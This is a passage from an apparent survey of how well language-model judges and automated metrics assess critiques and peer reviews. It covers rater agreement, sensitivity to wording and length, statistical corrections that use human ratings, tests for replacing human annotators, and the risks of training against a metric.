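The references may have helped GPT-4 Turbo partly because it had drafted them. GPT-4 was also one of the four models whose critiques it judged, so its own tendencies could have influenced both the references and the critiques. Human correction reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since annotators usually keep much of the draft they revise.

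Judges also did better on critiques of tasks whose answers can be checked. Averaged over all the models in the study, many of them weak, the correlation with human ratings was 0.23 for critiques of mathematics and code but 0.03 for critiques of translations, summaries and other ordinary text. Critiques of papers and arguments often contain claims that nobody can check by running a program, so the correlation of 0.23 may not apply to them.

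Lan and colleagues also tested whether critiques with higher scores were more useful. They had the model InternLM2-20B revise answers to mathematics and coding problems using feedback from three sources. The revisions were correct 7% of the time with feedback that scored 2.2 out of 10 on average, 10% with feedback that scored 7.5, and 51% with the human-checked references, which had a fixed score of 8. Accuracy rose with the feedback score, which supports the scoring, but the jump to 51% is harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo had the correct answers when it drafted the references, so its feedback could have given some of them away.

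### Newer judges and whole peer reviews

The 2025 evidence on peer reviews is less encouraging. *RottenReviews* (Ebrahimi, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2025) had 18 researchers rate 753 reviews from two machine-learning conferences and two journals on 13 dimensions. Three models rated the same reviews, and their agreement with the researchers, measured by Kendall's tau, was below 0.5 on every dimension. For overall quality, the best model, GPT-4o, reached 0.38, which means it ordered about 69% of pairs of reviews as the researchers did, leaving ties aside.

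People don't agree much better with each other. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) collected 24,638 ratings of reviews from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, for *Peer reviews of peer reviews*. When two people rated the overall quality of the same two reviews, they ranked them in opposite orders 28% of the time, again excluding ties. GPT-4o's error rate of about 31% is close to that, although the reviews and raters were different.

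In *RottenReviews*, both the people and the models saw only the review and the paper's title and abstract. They could judge whether a review sounded thorough, but they usually couldn't check whether its criticisms were true. The models agreed poorly with people on factuality, perhaps because both were partly guessing.

Other judges rate one review point at a time. In *The good, the bad and the constructive* (2025), Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues trained a small Llama model to rate how useful a review point is to the paper's authors. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports that the project had 1,430 human-labelled points and that the judge sees each point without the manuscript. Kuznetsov and colleagues later used this judge to study review quality over time, and they report that its weighted kappa with human scores is 0.51 for actionability and 0.53 for grounding.

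That is moderate agreement on qualities that are mostly visible in a point's text. Without the manuscript, the judge can detect that a point cites a specific table and proposes a specific change, but not that the change would be a mistake. Critique C would probably score well on grounding because it names the control group, and its wording doesn't reveal that the control group doesn't exist.

Agreement is higher on narrow questions about short texts. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 70B's judgements of 100 code review comments with judgements that two of the paper's authors made and then reconciled. Kappa was 0.85 for relevance, 0.76 for conciseness and 0.64 for clarity. Reconciling the human judgements made them more consistent, which probably raised these figures. In a single study, Phan and colleagues found a kappa of 0.69 when their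 judge identified aspects of a review but only 0.33 when it decided how severe a flaw was.

Language models show a similar pattern when they judge texts related to critiques. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares literature reviews, the judge's scores correlated with experts' at 0.55 on whether a draft covered the expected papers. The judge was worse at telling good analysis from plausible but wrong statements. Across 13 medical studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations with experts from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Because this range is so wide, a judge's performance on one task is a poor predictor of its performance on another.

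### Comparing a judge with an average of experts

*IdeaScientist* (2026) calls its judges a reasonable proxy for experts because the judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. On 50 research proposals, two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56, and the three best judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

This comparison overrates the judges because the average of two experts' scores is more reliable than one expert's scores. If one expert's reliability is 0.56, the average's is 2 × 0.56/(1 + 0.56) = 0.72. By the attenuation formula, a third, equally reliable expert should then correlate with the average at √(0.56 × 0.72) = 0.63, and a perfect judge at √0.72 = 0.85. The models were therefore probably a little worse than a third expert and well short of perfect, but with only 50 proposals, the gap between the models' 0.59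 and the third expert's 0.63 could easily be chance.

### Scoring a system with the metric it was built to satisfy

High scores from a judge mean less if a system has used the same judge to improve its output. *ReviewEval* (2025) argues that most metrics for generated reviews measure only similarity to human reviews, and adds metrics for qualities such as depth of analysis and actionable insights. By its own metrics, the paper's reviewing system beat expert reviews by 12.7% on depth and 47.6% on actionable insights. But the system revised its reviews using feedback from *ReviewEval*, and the experts had no such help. Some of the gain may be real, but showing how much would require independent human ratings.

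### The same review in different words

A judge that measures the content of a review should give it about the same score when only the wording and style change. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 674 human reviews of 160 machine-learning papers and 4,044 rewrites by language models, six for each review. The rewrites were meant to keep every judgement, argument and recommendation.

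Amirshahi and colleagues studied 29 metrics from four earlier projects: *ReviewEval*, *RottenReviews*, REMOR and ScholarPeer. They left out metrics meant to measure style, such as readability. GPT-5 mini scored the original and rewritten reviews using each project's prompts. For each metric, the researchers subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's and ran two tests on the differences.

The first, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, checks for a detectable shift. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then compares the sum of the ranks for increases with the sum for decreases. If rewriting has no systematic effect, the two sums should be similar. Amirshahi and colleagues tested 29 metrics, so they required a p-value below 0.05/29, or about 0.0017, to reduce the risk of false positives.

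This test can detect a shift too small to matter when there are many reviews. It can also miss a large shift when there are few, so finding no shift doesn't prove that a metric is stable. To address both problems, the second test, an equivalence test known as TOST (two one-sided tests), assumes that the average shift is at least as large as a chosen margin, in either direction. A metric counts as stable only if the data rule this out. The margin was 0.2 standard deviations of the metric's own differences, a conventional threshold for a small effect.

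Of the 29 metrics, 23 shifted significantly and failed the second test, and the other six showed no significant shift and passed as stable. These are some of the results:

| Metric | Scale | Average shift | Standard deviation of shifts | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0–5 | +0.383 | 0.305 | 0.061 | shifted |
| Overall score | 0–100 | +5.573 | 3.085 | 0.617 | shifted |
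| Overall depth | 0–1 | +0.058 | 0.149 | 0.030 | shifted |
| Analytical depth, relative to a human review | 1–10 | −1.192 | 0.782 | 0.156 | shifted |
| Relevance to the paper | 0–5 | +0.012 | 0.060 | 0.012 | shifted |
| Number of insights | no upper limit | −0.356 | 4.577 | 0.915 | stable |
| Actionability score | 0–1 | +0.001 | 0.058 | 0.012 | stable |
| Presence of criticism | 0–1 | +0.017 | 0.166 | 0.033 | stable |

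The six stable metrics concern fairly concrete content. Three are from *ReviewEval* and measure the number of insights, the number of actionable insights and actionability. The other three are from REMOR and measure how much of a review consists of criticism, comments on materials and methods, and comments on results and discussion. Broad ratings of depth, fairness, constructiveness and overall quality all changed.

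How a metric is built seems to matter as much as the quality it is named after. Both *ReviewEval* and *RottenReviews* have a metric for actionability. The *ReviewEval* metric was stable, with an average shift of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the *RottenReviews* metric rose by 0.291 on a scale from 0 to 5.

When the researchers repeated the study with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 24 of the 29 metrics kept their classification. But three of the five exceptions were REMOR's stable metrics, so only the three from *ReviewEval* were stable with both judges. REMOR's criticism metric was already a marginal case, with p-values very close to the cut-off in both tests.

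### Whether the rewrites kept the content

Three computer science graduate students checked 50 pairs of original and rewritten reviews, with two students judging each pair. Their average ratings for faithfulness were 4.28, 4.96 and 4.28 out of 5. In 94% of the judgements, they said the two versions would give an author essentially the same feedback.

The other 6% can't explain the largest shifts. Each of them would have had to gain more than 6 points on a 5-point scale to produce the whole average rise of 0.383 in comprehensiveness. Smaller content changes across many rewrites could still have contributed, since two of the three students gave average ratings well below 5.

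Some of the shifts may also be reasonable. A clearer suggestion is easier to act on, and a politer review may deserve a higher rating for constructiveness. A change in comprehensiveness or depth is harder to defend, because a reviewer who phrases the same comments better hasn't examined more of the paper or read it more closely.

### Metrics that compare a review with a human one

Most of the metrics that shifted gave the rewrites higher scores, but all five from ScholarPeer gave them lower ones. ScholarPeer scores a review by comparing it with a human review of the same paper. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the rewrites were less like the human review, so the judge scored them lower even though the content was the same.

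That is plausible, but ScholarPeer was the only one of the four projects with such an anchor. It also has its own prompts and scale, and the study can't separate their effects from the anchor's. The results do show that adding a human review can reverse a judge's style bias rather than remove it.

The direction of a metric's bias matters when researchers compare human reviews with generated ones. A metric that rewards the style of language models will favour generated reviews, while one that rewards similarity to human writing will favour human reviews. *LitReview Arena* reports an extreme case with literature reviews. Experts ranked human drafts first, but on overall usefulness the language-model judge gave human drafts an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a gap that large means the higher-rated side should win practically every time.

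Even modest biases can matter when the differences of interest are small. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) used AI to annotate 4,244 reviews from two conferences. Reviews from the more open conference were about 6.5% more correct and 2.2% more complete. The study used relatively concrete measures, such as the share of incorrect statements, which may be less sensitive to style. If it had used a broad quality rating instead, a difference in writing style between the conferences could easily have produced gaps of that size.

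### How the margin affects the result

The labels "shifted" and "stable" depend on the margin, as Amirshahi and colleagues acknowledge. The margin is wider for metrics whose scores change less consistently. The rating for relevance to the paper moved by only 0.012 points out of 5, too little to notice in practice, but was labelled "shifted" because its margin was also 0.012. The number of insights changed by 0.356 on average but was labelled "stable" because its margin was 0.915.

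The average can also stay stable while scores for single reviews change a lot. The number of insights had a standard deviation of 4.6, so a rewrite often gained or lost several insights even though it was supposed to keep the same content. These changes mostly cancel out over many reviews, which makes the metric suitable for comparing groups. But an editor who used it to choose between two reviews could get a different answer if someone rephrased one of them.

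A fixed margin of 5% of each scale would change some of the results. All seven REMOR metrics had average shifts within that margin, including the four that the study classified as shifted. Six of the eight *RottenReviews* ratings, including comprehensiveness and fairness, would still have shifted by more than the margin. The choice of margin therefore affects the exact count of 23 but not the finding that broad ratings are sensitive to wording.

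### People also reward length

People tend to rate longer reviews higher. In the data from Ebrahimi and colleagues, word count tracked human ratings of overall quality better than GPT-4o did, with a tau of 0.51 compared with 0.38. Longer reviews often contain more useful comments, so this preference is not necessarily a bias.

Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to separate the effects of length and content. They lengthened 10 reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the headings and multiple-choice answers as sentences. Each of 458 experienced reviewers then rated either the original or the long version of one review.

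The long versions averaged 4.29 out of 7 and the originals 3.73. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen rating of a long version had a 64% chance of being higher than one of the original, counting ties as half. The effect was largest for coverage, which rose by 0.83 points on a 5-point scale, and smallest for understanding of the paper, which rose by 0.25. Repeating the abstract evidently makes a review look more complete, even though it covers nothing new.

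The raters had not reviewed these papers themselves, and someone who knew a paper well might be less impressed by padding. Still, the raters had relevant expertise and access to the paper, which many raters of critiques lack.

### Automated metrics on lengthened reviews

Mori, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *WarrantScore*, tested whether automated metrics have the same weakness. Their own metric examines the link between a reviewer's claims and evidence. For each claim with evidence, a language model writes a warrant, the unstated assumption that connects the two. For example, the absence of a control group supports B's conclusion only if marks can rise without the app. A second model checks that the warrant is acceptable, and a third marks its plausibility on a four-point scale. The warrant rate is the average plausibility over all claims, with 0 for claims that have no evidence, and

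WarrantScore = warrant rate × number of words

An older metric, SubstanScore, multiplies the share of claims with evidence by the number of words.

Mori and colleagues compared these metrics with human ratings of how well 50 reviews were supported and how objective 509 others were. They also added a generated summary to the end of each of 1,000 reviews, which raised the average length from 337 words to 572.

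| Metric | Spearman correlation with people, 50 reviews | Same, 509 reviews | Average, original reviews | Average, lengthened reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.77 | 0.33 | 337 | 572 |
| Share of claims with evidence | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SubstanScore | 0.70 | 0.25 | 163 | 285 |
| Warrant rate | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| WarrantScore | 0.82 | 0.27 | 105 | 175 |
| Model trained on human ratings | | 0.49 | 1.68 | 1.05 |

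Multiplying both metrics by the number of words brings them closer to the human ratings, but it also lets a reviewer raise the score by about two-thirds or more by adding a redundant summary. Adding the summary hardly changes the two rates themselves, because it repeats claims and evidence in roughly the same proportions.

The language model judge contributed little to WarrantScore's best result. When Mori and colleagues replaced the judge's plausibility marks with random numbers, the typical correlation on the 50 reviews fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. The marks helped more on the 509 reviews, where they raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.27, but word count alone reached 0.33 on the same reviews.

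The trained model had the highest correlation on the 509 reviews, but it did badly on the summaries, where its average score fell by more than a third. It also scored reviews that a separate language model had labelled deficient slightly higher than those labelled sufficient. The warrant rate put the two groups in the right order, although its correlation with human judgement was only 0.18. Labels from a model are weak evidence of quality, but the results show that the metric with the highest correlation doesn't always respond most sensibly when the reviews change.

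### Agreement that comes from length

If people and a judge both give longer critiques higher scores, their scores will correlate even if the judge can't recognise a good critique. In this invented example, a judge and a human rater each give eight critiques a score out of 10.

| Critique | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
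| Human rating | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Judge's score | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Over all eight critiques, the correlation is 0.8, which most papers would report as strong agreement, but it is 0 among the four short critiques and also among the four long ones. The judge and the rater both put every long critique above every short one, but when two critiques are the same length, the judge agrees with the rater about which is better no more often than chance.

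Comparing critiques of similar length exposes the problem directly. When lengths vary too much for neat groups, researchers can use a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two sets of scores agree after removing what length predicts about each:

partial r = (r_JH − r_JL × r_HL)/√((1 − r_JL²)(1 − r_HL²))

Here r_JH is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ratings, and r_JL and r_HL are their correlations with length. In the example, both correlations with length are 0.894, and their product is 0.8. The top of the fraction is therefore 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the partial correlation is also 0.

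The same formula works for Kendall's tau, so it can show how much length might contribute to GPT-4o's tau of 0.38 with human ratings in *RottenReviews*. The human ratings had a tau of 0.51 with length. If GPT-4o's ratings had a tau of 0.2 with length, its partial tau with the human ratings would be 0.33, and most of the agreement would remain. If they had a tau of 0.5 with length, the partial tau would be only 0.17. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless a paper reports the judge's correlation with length as well as its agreement with people.

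Matching can control for more than length. Goldberg and colleagues tested whether authors prefer favourable reviews of their own papers. They paired a review recommending acceptance with one recommending rejection of the same paper, where the longer review was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter and other people had rated the two within a point of each other. Over 418 such pairs, authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher out of 7. A judge that gave higher scores to praise would therefore agree with authors' ratings better than one that ignored it, even on reviews of equal length.

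If thorough critics write more because they find more faults, length is partly a result of quality, and a partial correlation that controls for length will underestimate a judge that correctly rewards thoroughness. Padding the critiques avoids this problem because it changes their length but not the faults they identify. Rewriting them similarly changes their polish but not those faults, which is useful because polish is harder to control for statistically, as no simple count measures it.

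## When a metric can be relied on

An editor who wants a warning about careless reviews needs much less from a metric than a developer who trains a model on it. The table lists four uses, from the least demanding to the most.

| Use | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Flagging weak critiques for a person to read | How many weak critiques the flag catches at the chosen cut-off, and how many good ones it catches with them |
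| Ranking critique-writing systems | Agreement with people over systems that are close in quality |
| Scoring single critiques | Agreement on critiques of the same work, about as close as another human rater's |
| Training a critique writer | Agreement on the critiques that the trained model writes |

### Flagging weak critiques

A flag only sends a critique to a person, so a false alarm takes some reading time but doesn't reject a good critique. Even a metric that correlates moderately with human ratings can help. If scores follow a normal distribution and the correlation is 0.5, about 32% of the critiques in the metric's lowest tenth are also in the raters' lowest tenth, compared with 10% for a random pick. The flag still misses 68% of the weakest critiques, so the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a critique is good.

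A correlation also doesn't show where on the scale a metric's errors fall. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had people check 1,455 answers that older systems gave to open questions, and they judged 355 wrong. Flagging every answer with a ROUGE-L score below 0.5 would have caught 336 (95%) of the wrong answers, but also 815 of the 1,100 correct ones. Only 29% of the flagged answers would have been wrong, slightly more than the 24% among all answers. A high score was more informative, since only 6% of the answers above 0.5 were wrong.

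Those were short factual answers. High overlap is less reassuring for critiques, because a false critique like C can share most of its wording with a true one. An editor should therefore have people rate a random sample of flagged and unflagged critiques before relying on a flag.

### Ranking systems

A judge can be right about most items and still rank systems in the wrong order. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that the ranking can even reverse completely. Suppose two critics each decide whether 100 proofs are valid, and a judge's verdicts serve as the answer key. The judge is right about 80 proofs. The first critic is right about the same 80 and 5 more, and the second about the same 80 and 15 more. The first critic agrees with the judge on 95 proofs, the 80 that both get right and the 15 that both get wrong, while the second agrees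 on only 85. The second critic is better but scores lower, because each of its extra correct verdicts differs from the key and is marked as a mistake.

This requires the extreme assumption that critics are right wherever the judge is, but milder versions occur in practice. Llama 3 70B correctly answers 79% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. When Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the answer key, the ranking of ten leading models from mid-2024 changed considerably. They also show that if a judge agrees with the true yes/no scores at a rate of a, it can guarantee the order of two systems only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − a). That threshold is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement and 2 points at 99%.

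This guarantee covers the worst case, and most judges will do better. In practice, though, developers usually compare similar systems. Xu, Gaur and colleagues found in *The Progress Illusion* that every judge they tested correlated weakly with human judgements when the models were close in quality. A system-level correlation is therefore useful evidence only if the tested systems were about as close in quality as the ones a developer wants to rank.

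### Combining a metric with human ratings

Researchers don't have to choose between a cheap, biased metric and a small number of human ratings. Chaganty and colleagues combined the two with a control variate, a standard statistical method for reducing random error. People rate a random sample of the critiques, and the metric scores all of them. The estimate of the average human rating is then

corrected average = average human rating − λ × (average metric score of the rated critiques − average metric score of all critiques)

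If the rated sample happens to contain unusually good critiques, its metric scores will probably be above average too, and the formula lowers the estimate. If the metric consistently scores critiques 2 points too high, that bias appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels out. The metric and the raters don't need to use the same scale.

The number λ sets how strongly the metric corrects the estimate. Let Y be the human rating, G the metric score, n the number of rated critiques and r the correlation between Y and G. If the metric has scored so many critiques that its overall average is practically exact, the variance of the estimate is

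(Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, G) + λ² Var(G))/n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, G)/Var(G), which is r times the standard deviation of Y divided by that of G. Substituting this value gives

Var(Y) × (1 − r²)/n

Without the metric, the variance is Var(Y)/n, so using the metric multiplies the variance by 1 − r². Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, the metric reduces the number of ratings needed for a given precision by a fraction r². Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can guarantee a lower variance from the same information.

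Suppose a system has written 10,000 critiques and people rate 200 of them from 1 to 5. The ratings average 3.20 with a standard deviation of 1. A metric from 0 to 10 averages 6.4 on the 200 rated critiques and 6.1 on all 10,000, with a standard deviation of 2, and it correlates with the ratings at 0.5. Then λ is 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25, and the corrected average is 3.20 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 3.125. This table shows how the precision depends on r:

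| r | Share of ratings saved | Human ratings needed for the same precision without the metric | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 200 | ±0.139 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 220 | ±0.132 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 267 | ±0.120 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1,053 | ±0.060 |

A correlation of 0.5, which many papers present as respectable, is equivalent to 67 extra ratings. The gains are large only at higher correlations, which critique metrics seldom reach.

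In this formula, r is the correlation with the observed ratings, including their errors. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a metric with a true correlation of 0.8 has an observed correlation of 0.57 and saves 32% of the ratings, instead of the 64% that the true correlation would imply. Even a perfect metric would save only half of these ratings, because it can't remove the raters' random errors from the average.

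Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a more general method based on the same idea. It gives valid confidence intervals for averages, medians and regression coefficients without assuming anything about how good the predictions are. The simplest version for averages sets λ to 1, which can make the estimate less precise. If a judge's scores have the same scale and spread as the raters' scores and correlate with them at 0.3, the variance is 40% higher than it would be without the judge. A later version, PPI++, estimates the best value of λ from the data. In this example, the best value is 0.3.

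The critiques that people rate must be chosen at random. If people only rate critiques that the metric scored low, the rated sample no longer represents the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most applications to AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, and develops a version for cases where it does. The method also estimates only averages, so it can show which of two systems writes better critiques, but it doesn't make the score of any single critique more accurate. If the raters give padded critiques higher scores, the corrected average will also be higher for systems that pad their critiques.

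### Savings in practice

In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues used automated metrics to evaluate summaries and answers to questions with 7% to 13% fewer human ratings. The reduction was small partly because the metrics were weak, but also because the human ratings contained random error. Without that error, they estimate that the same metrics would have saved about 30% to 41% of the ratings. They also asked people to correct summaries instead of rating them, and measured how much each person changed. This cut the random error, relative to the real differences between summaries, to about a third of what it was with ratings. But each correction cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating, so needing fewer judgements didn't necessarily save money.

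Researchers usually want to compare two systems. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* shows that the saving in human annotation is then the squared correlation between the difference in the two systems' human ratings of an item and the difference in their metric scores for it. These correlations tend to be lower than those for single outputs. A hard source text may lower both systems' ratings, but detecting this does not raise a metric's correlation once one system's scores are subtracted from the other's. In Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, the average correlation was 0.43 for single outputs and 0.25 for differences.

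The best metric would save 16% of the human ratings for English-to-German translation, 14% for English-to-Russian, 9% for Chinese-to-English and 19% for English-to-Chinese. BLEU would save at most 1.4% for any pair, even though it correlated with human ratings at 0.81 across the 15 English-to-Russian systems. A high system-level correlation therefore doesn't mean a metric will save much work.

Comparisons are still better when people rate both systems' outputs for the same items. Using separate items raised the variance of human-only comparisons by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. For critiques, raters would judge both systems' critiques of the same papers, which could easily save more ratings than any metric.

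In the same paper, nominal 95% intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Adding human ratings brought this close to 95%, with narrower intervals than human ratings alone gave. With only 20 rated items, however, the standard test found a difference between equally good systems up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%, largely because 20 ratings are too few to estimate the correction well. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random and recalculates the result, kept the error rate near 5%.

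Better judges will raise these savings, but Dorner and colleagues found a limit for yes/no scores. If the judge agrees with the true scores less often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, the squared correlation can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. In their tests, judges exceeded this limit only when they assessed much weaker models. The limit probably matters for critiques of research, where deciding whether an objection is sound can take as much skill as raising it. It matters less where critiques are easier to check, as when a critic names a line of code that a program can test.

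*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) concludes that correcting a judge's bias requires a set of human labels, and that the corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone only under some conditions.

### Letting a judge replace a rater

To score single critiques, a judge has to be about as good as the person it would replace. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of this. At least three people and the judge rate the same 50 to 100 items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge's ratings or that person's are closer to the other people's.

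Suppose three people give a critique a 2, a 3 and a 5, and the judge gives it a 4. The test measures closeness by the root mean square of the differences.

| Rater left out | Remaining ratings | Judge's distance | Left-out rater's distance | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who gave a 2 | 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 2.24 | judge |
| B, who gave a 3 | 2 and 5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | tie |
| C, who gave a 5 | 2 and 3 | 1.58 | 2.55 | judge |

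Over 100 critiques, the judge might be closer than rater A on 45, A closer on 38, and the two tied on 17. Because the judge is so much cheaper, Calderon and colleagues allow it to fall behind by up to 20 percentage points if the raters are experts, 15 if they are skilled and 10 if they are crowd workers. A t-test then checks whether the judge is reliably within that allowance. With the 20-point allowance, t is about −3 and the judge is reliably within it. If the 45 and 38 were swapped, t would be about −1.4, and 100 critiques would be too few to show this. After a correction for running several tests, the judge passes if it is reliably within the allowance for at least half of the raters.

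Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine datasets with some form of prompt, but results within a dataset varied by the quality being judged. For summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. For photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed for colour but struggled with shape. A model that judges critiques likewise needs a separate test for each dimension, since passing for writing quality wouldn't justify using it to judge depth.

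A higher correlation didn't ensure a pass. GPT-4o correlated with human ratings of summaries at 0.54 but failed against all three experts. GPT-4o-mini correlated with ratings of prompts at only 0.46 but succeeded against 92% of the raters, even with a smaller allowance. The summary experts were harder to match because their ratings correlated with each other at 0.74, compared with 0.41 for the prompt raters. Calderon and colleagues also suggest that the uneven spread of the summary ratings distorted the result. Giving GPT-4o-mini four worked examples in its prompt raised its average success rate on summaries from 0 to 77%.

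When raters disagree a lot, a judge can pass the test without reading the critiques. If random error makes up more than half of the variance in a single rater's scores, then more than half the time, a judge that gives every critique the average rating will be closer to the remaining raters than the left-out rater is. The prompt ratings, with a correlation of 0.41, appear to be in that range, so a judge that ignored the prompts might have passed. Ratings of a critique's depth could be in that range too.

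*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses a different comparison, which should catch a judge that always gives the average rating. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human ratings for each item, replaces one rating with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by at most 10%. With three raters and an alpha of 0.5, alpha therefore has to stay above 0.45. The judge that always gives the average would lower it to about 0.25.

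This version also works when different people rate different items, which is usual for peer reviews. It often needs only about 100 items, but Omar and colleagues recommend it only if human agreement is at least 0.2. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 95 with the best prompt for each. Current models can replace a rater on some tasks, but a researcher still has to check whether a model can do so on the task at hand.

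A pass on either test shows that a judge resembles the raters, including in their mistakes. If people overrate padded critiques, a judge that does the same will pass more easily than one that doesn't, so it is useful to add a test with padded critiques. A pass applies only to the model and prompt tested. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges of different sizes and versions on the same answers. Going from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size reliably improved the judgements, but moving from one MiniMax release to the next did not. A new version of a judge therefore needs a new test, even if it is a better model overall. The paper also found that asking the same judge several times added little when its errors were correlated.

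### Training on a metric

A metric's correlation with human ratings describes the critiques used to measure it, and training a model to raise the metric changes the critiques the model writes. Even without training, selecting critiques by score changes which ones are used. Suppose a model writes 100 critiques of a paper and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the chosen critique's score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.5, its expected human rating is 1.25 standard deviations above average, which is a real improvement but half as large as the gain in score.

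Training on a metric can do more damage because it can produce kinds of text that were absent from the test. Hardly any reviewer would write a sentence that names all six topics in the tutoring example and says nothing about them, so such sentences don't affect a topic count's correlation with human ratings. Training on the topic count would give them the maximum score. Training on an overlap metric would reward stock phrases that appear in many reference critiques. Judges have a similar problem. Of the 29 metrics that Amirshahi and colleagues tested, 23 shifted when only the wording of a review changed, so a model could learn to raise many of those scores without finding another fault.

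Chaganty and colleagues cite an early example from summarisation, a 2008 analysis by Conroy and Dang of contest systems that developers had tuned for ROUGE. The systems eventually matched human-written summaries on ROUGE but had hardly improved in human evaluations. Chaganty and colleagues also cite a 2016 translation system to show that tuning for an overlap metric can make human scores worse.

The gains reported for critiques are often on other measures, such as the models' ability to choose between two answers in *EnGRICH*. REMOR trains a reviewing model on a reward built from human preferences. That is a better starting point than word overlap, but several of REMOR's metrics were among those that changed with wording. The code-analysis tools in CRScore++ should help, because a critique's phrasing can't change what they find in the code.

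Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, optimised papers, rather than critiques, against an AI reviewer. They took 30 submissions to ICLR, 25 of them rejected, and had an AI system revise the code, experiments and text over five rounds. An AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions wrote the feedback for most rounds and scored every version. The scores rose steadily, and by much more than when the system was given the same general instruction to review its own work each round.

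Because one AI reviewer both guided the revisions and scored them, Vats and colleagues had a second AI reviewer score the same versions without showing its feedback to the revising system. The second reviewer's scores also rose, so the gains weren't limited to the first reviewer. But two language models can share the same biases. On other ICLR papers, the two reviewers' scores correlated with average human ratings at only 0.57 and 0.51, so both scores could rise without people seeing an improvement. Human ratings of the revised papers would be stronger evidence.

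A developer can detect the problem by collecting new human ratings during training. In the example with 10,000 critiques, the metric averaged 6.1 and the corrected human average was about 3.1. Suppose training raises the metric's average to 8.5. With λ at 0.25, that rise of 2.4 should add 0.6 to the human average, bringing it to about 3.7. If people rate 200 of the new critiques and their ratings average 3.2, most of the expected gain is missing. The developer can't detect this from the old ratings because they are for critiques that the model no longer writes.

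### Whether a critique leads to a better revision

Researchers can test a critique by using it to revise the work. RealCritic, a 2025 benchmark, scores critiques by whether they lead to a correct revision. Lan and colleagues used the same idea on a smaller scale when they revised mathematics and code, as did Sun and colleagues when they compared revised answers. For work with a checkable answer, this is a better measure than human ratings, which padding may raise without helping to correct the work.

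A test of whether critiques improve a model's answers has to include correct answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 problems, 60 of them correctly, and revises each answer after reading a critique of it. It fixes 16 of the 40 wrong answers but spoils 9 of the 60 correct ones, so it ends with 67 correct. A test on the wrong answers alone would show a 40% repair rate, and a critic that called every answer wrong could do well on it. A comparison without critiques is also necessary. If the model reaches 65 correct answers when it is only told to check its work, the critiques added only 2.

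A critique can also succeed by stating the correct answer. That is fine if the aim is to fix the work, but success then reflects the critic's ability to solve problems more than its ability to explain what went wrong.

Revision tests also favour faults that are easy to fix. Vats and colleagues report that their system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty. The system had instructions to keep each paper's central contribution and to record a concern as unresolved if addressing it would change that contribution, so the lower rate doesn't mean that the criticisms of ideas were worse.

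The tutoring report has the same problem. Its author could act on most of Critique A in an afternoon by labelling the axes, rewording a sentence and citing some earlier research, but acting on Critique B would require a new study with a control group. A score based on how many points the author resolved would rank A's nitpicks far above B's objection, which undermines the whole report. A human rating of importance would be a better measure here.

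### Planted faults and authors' responses

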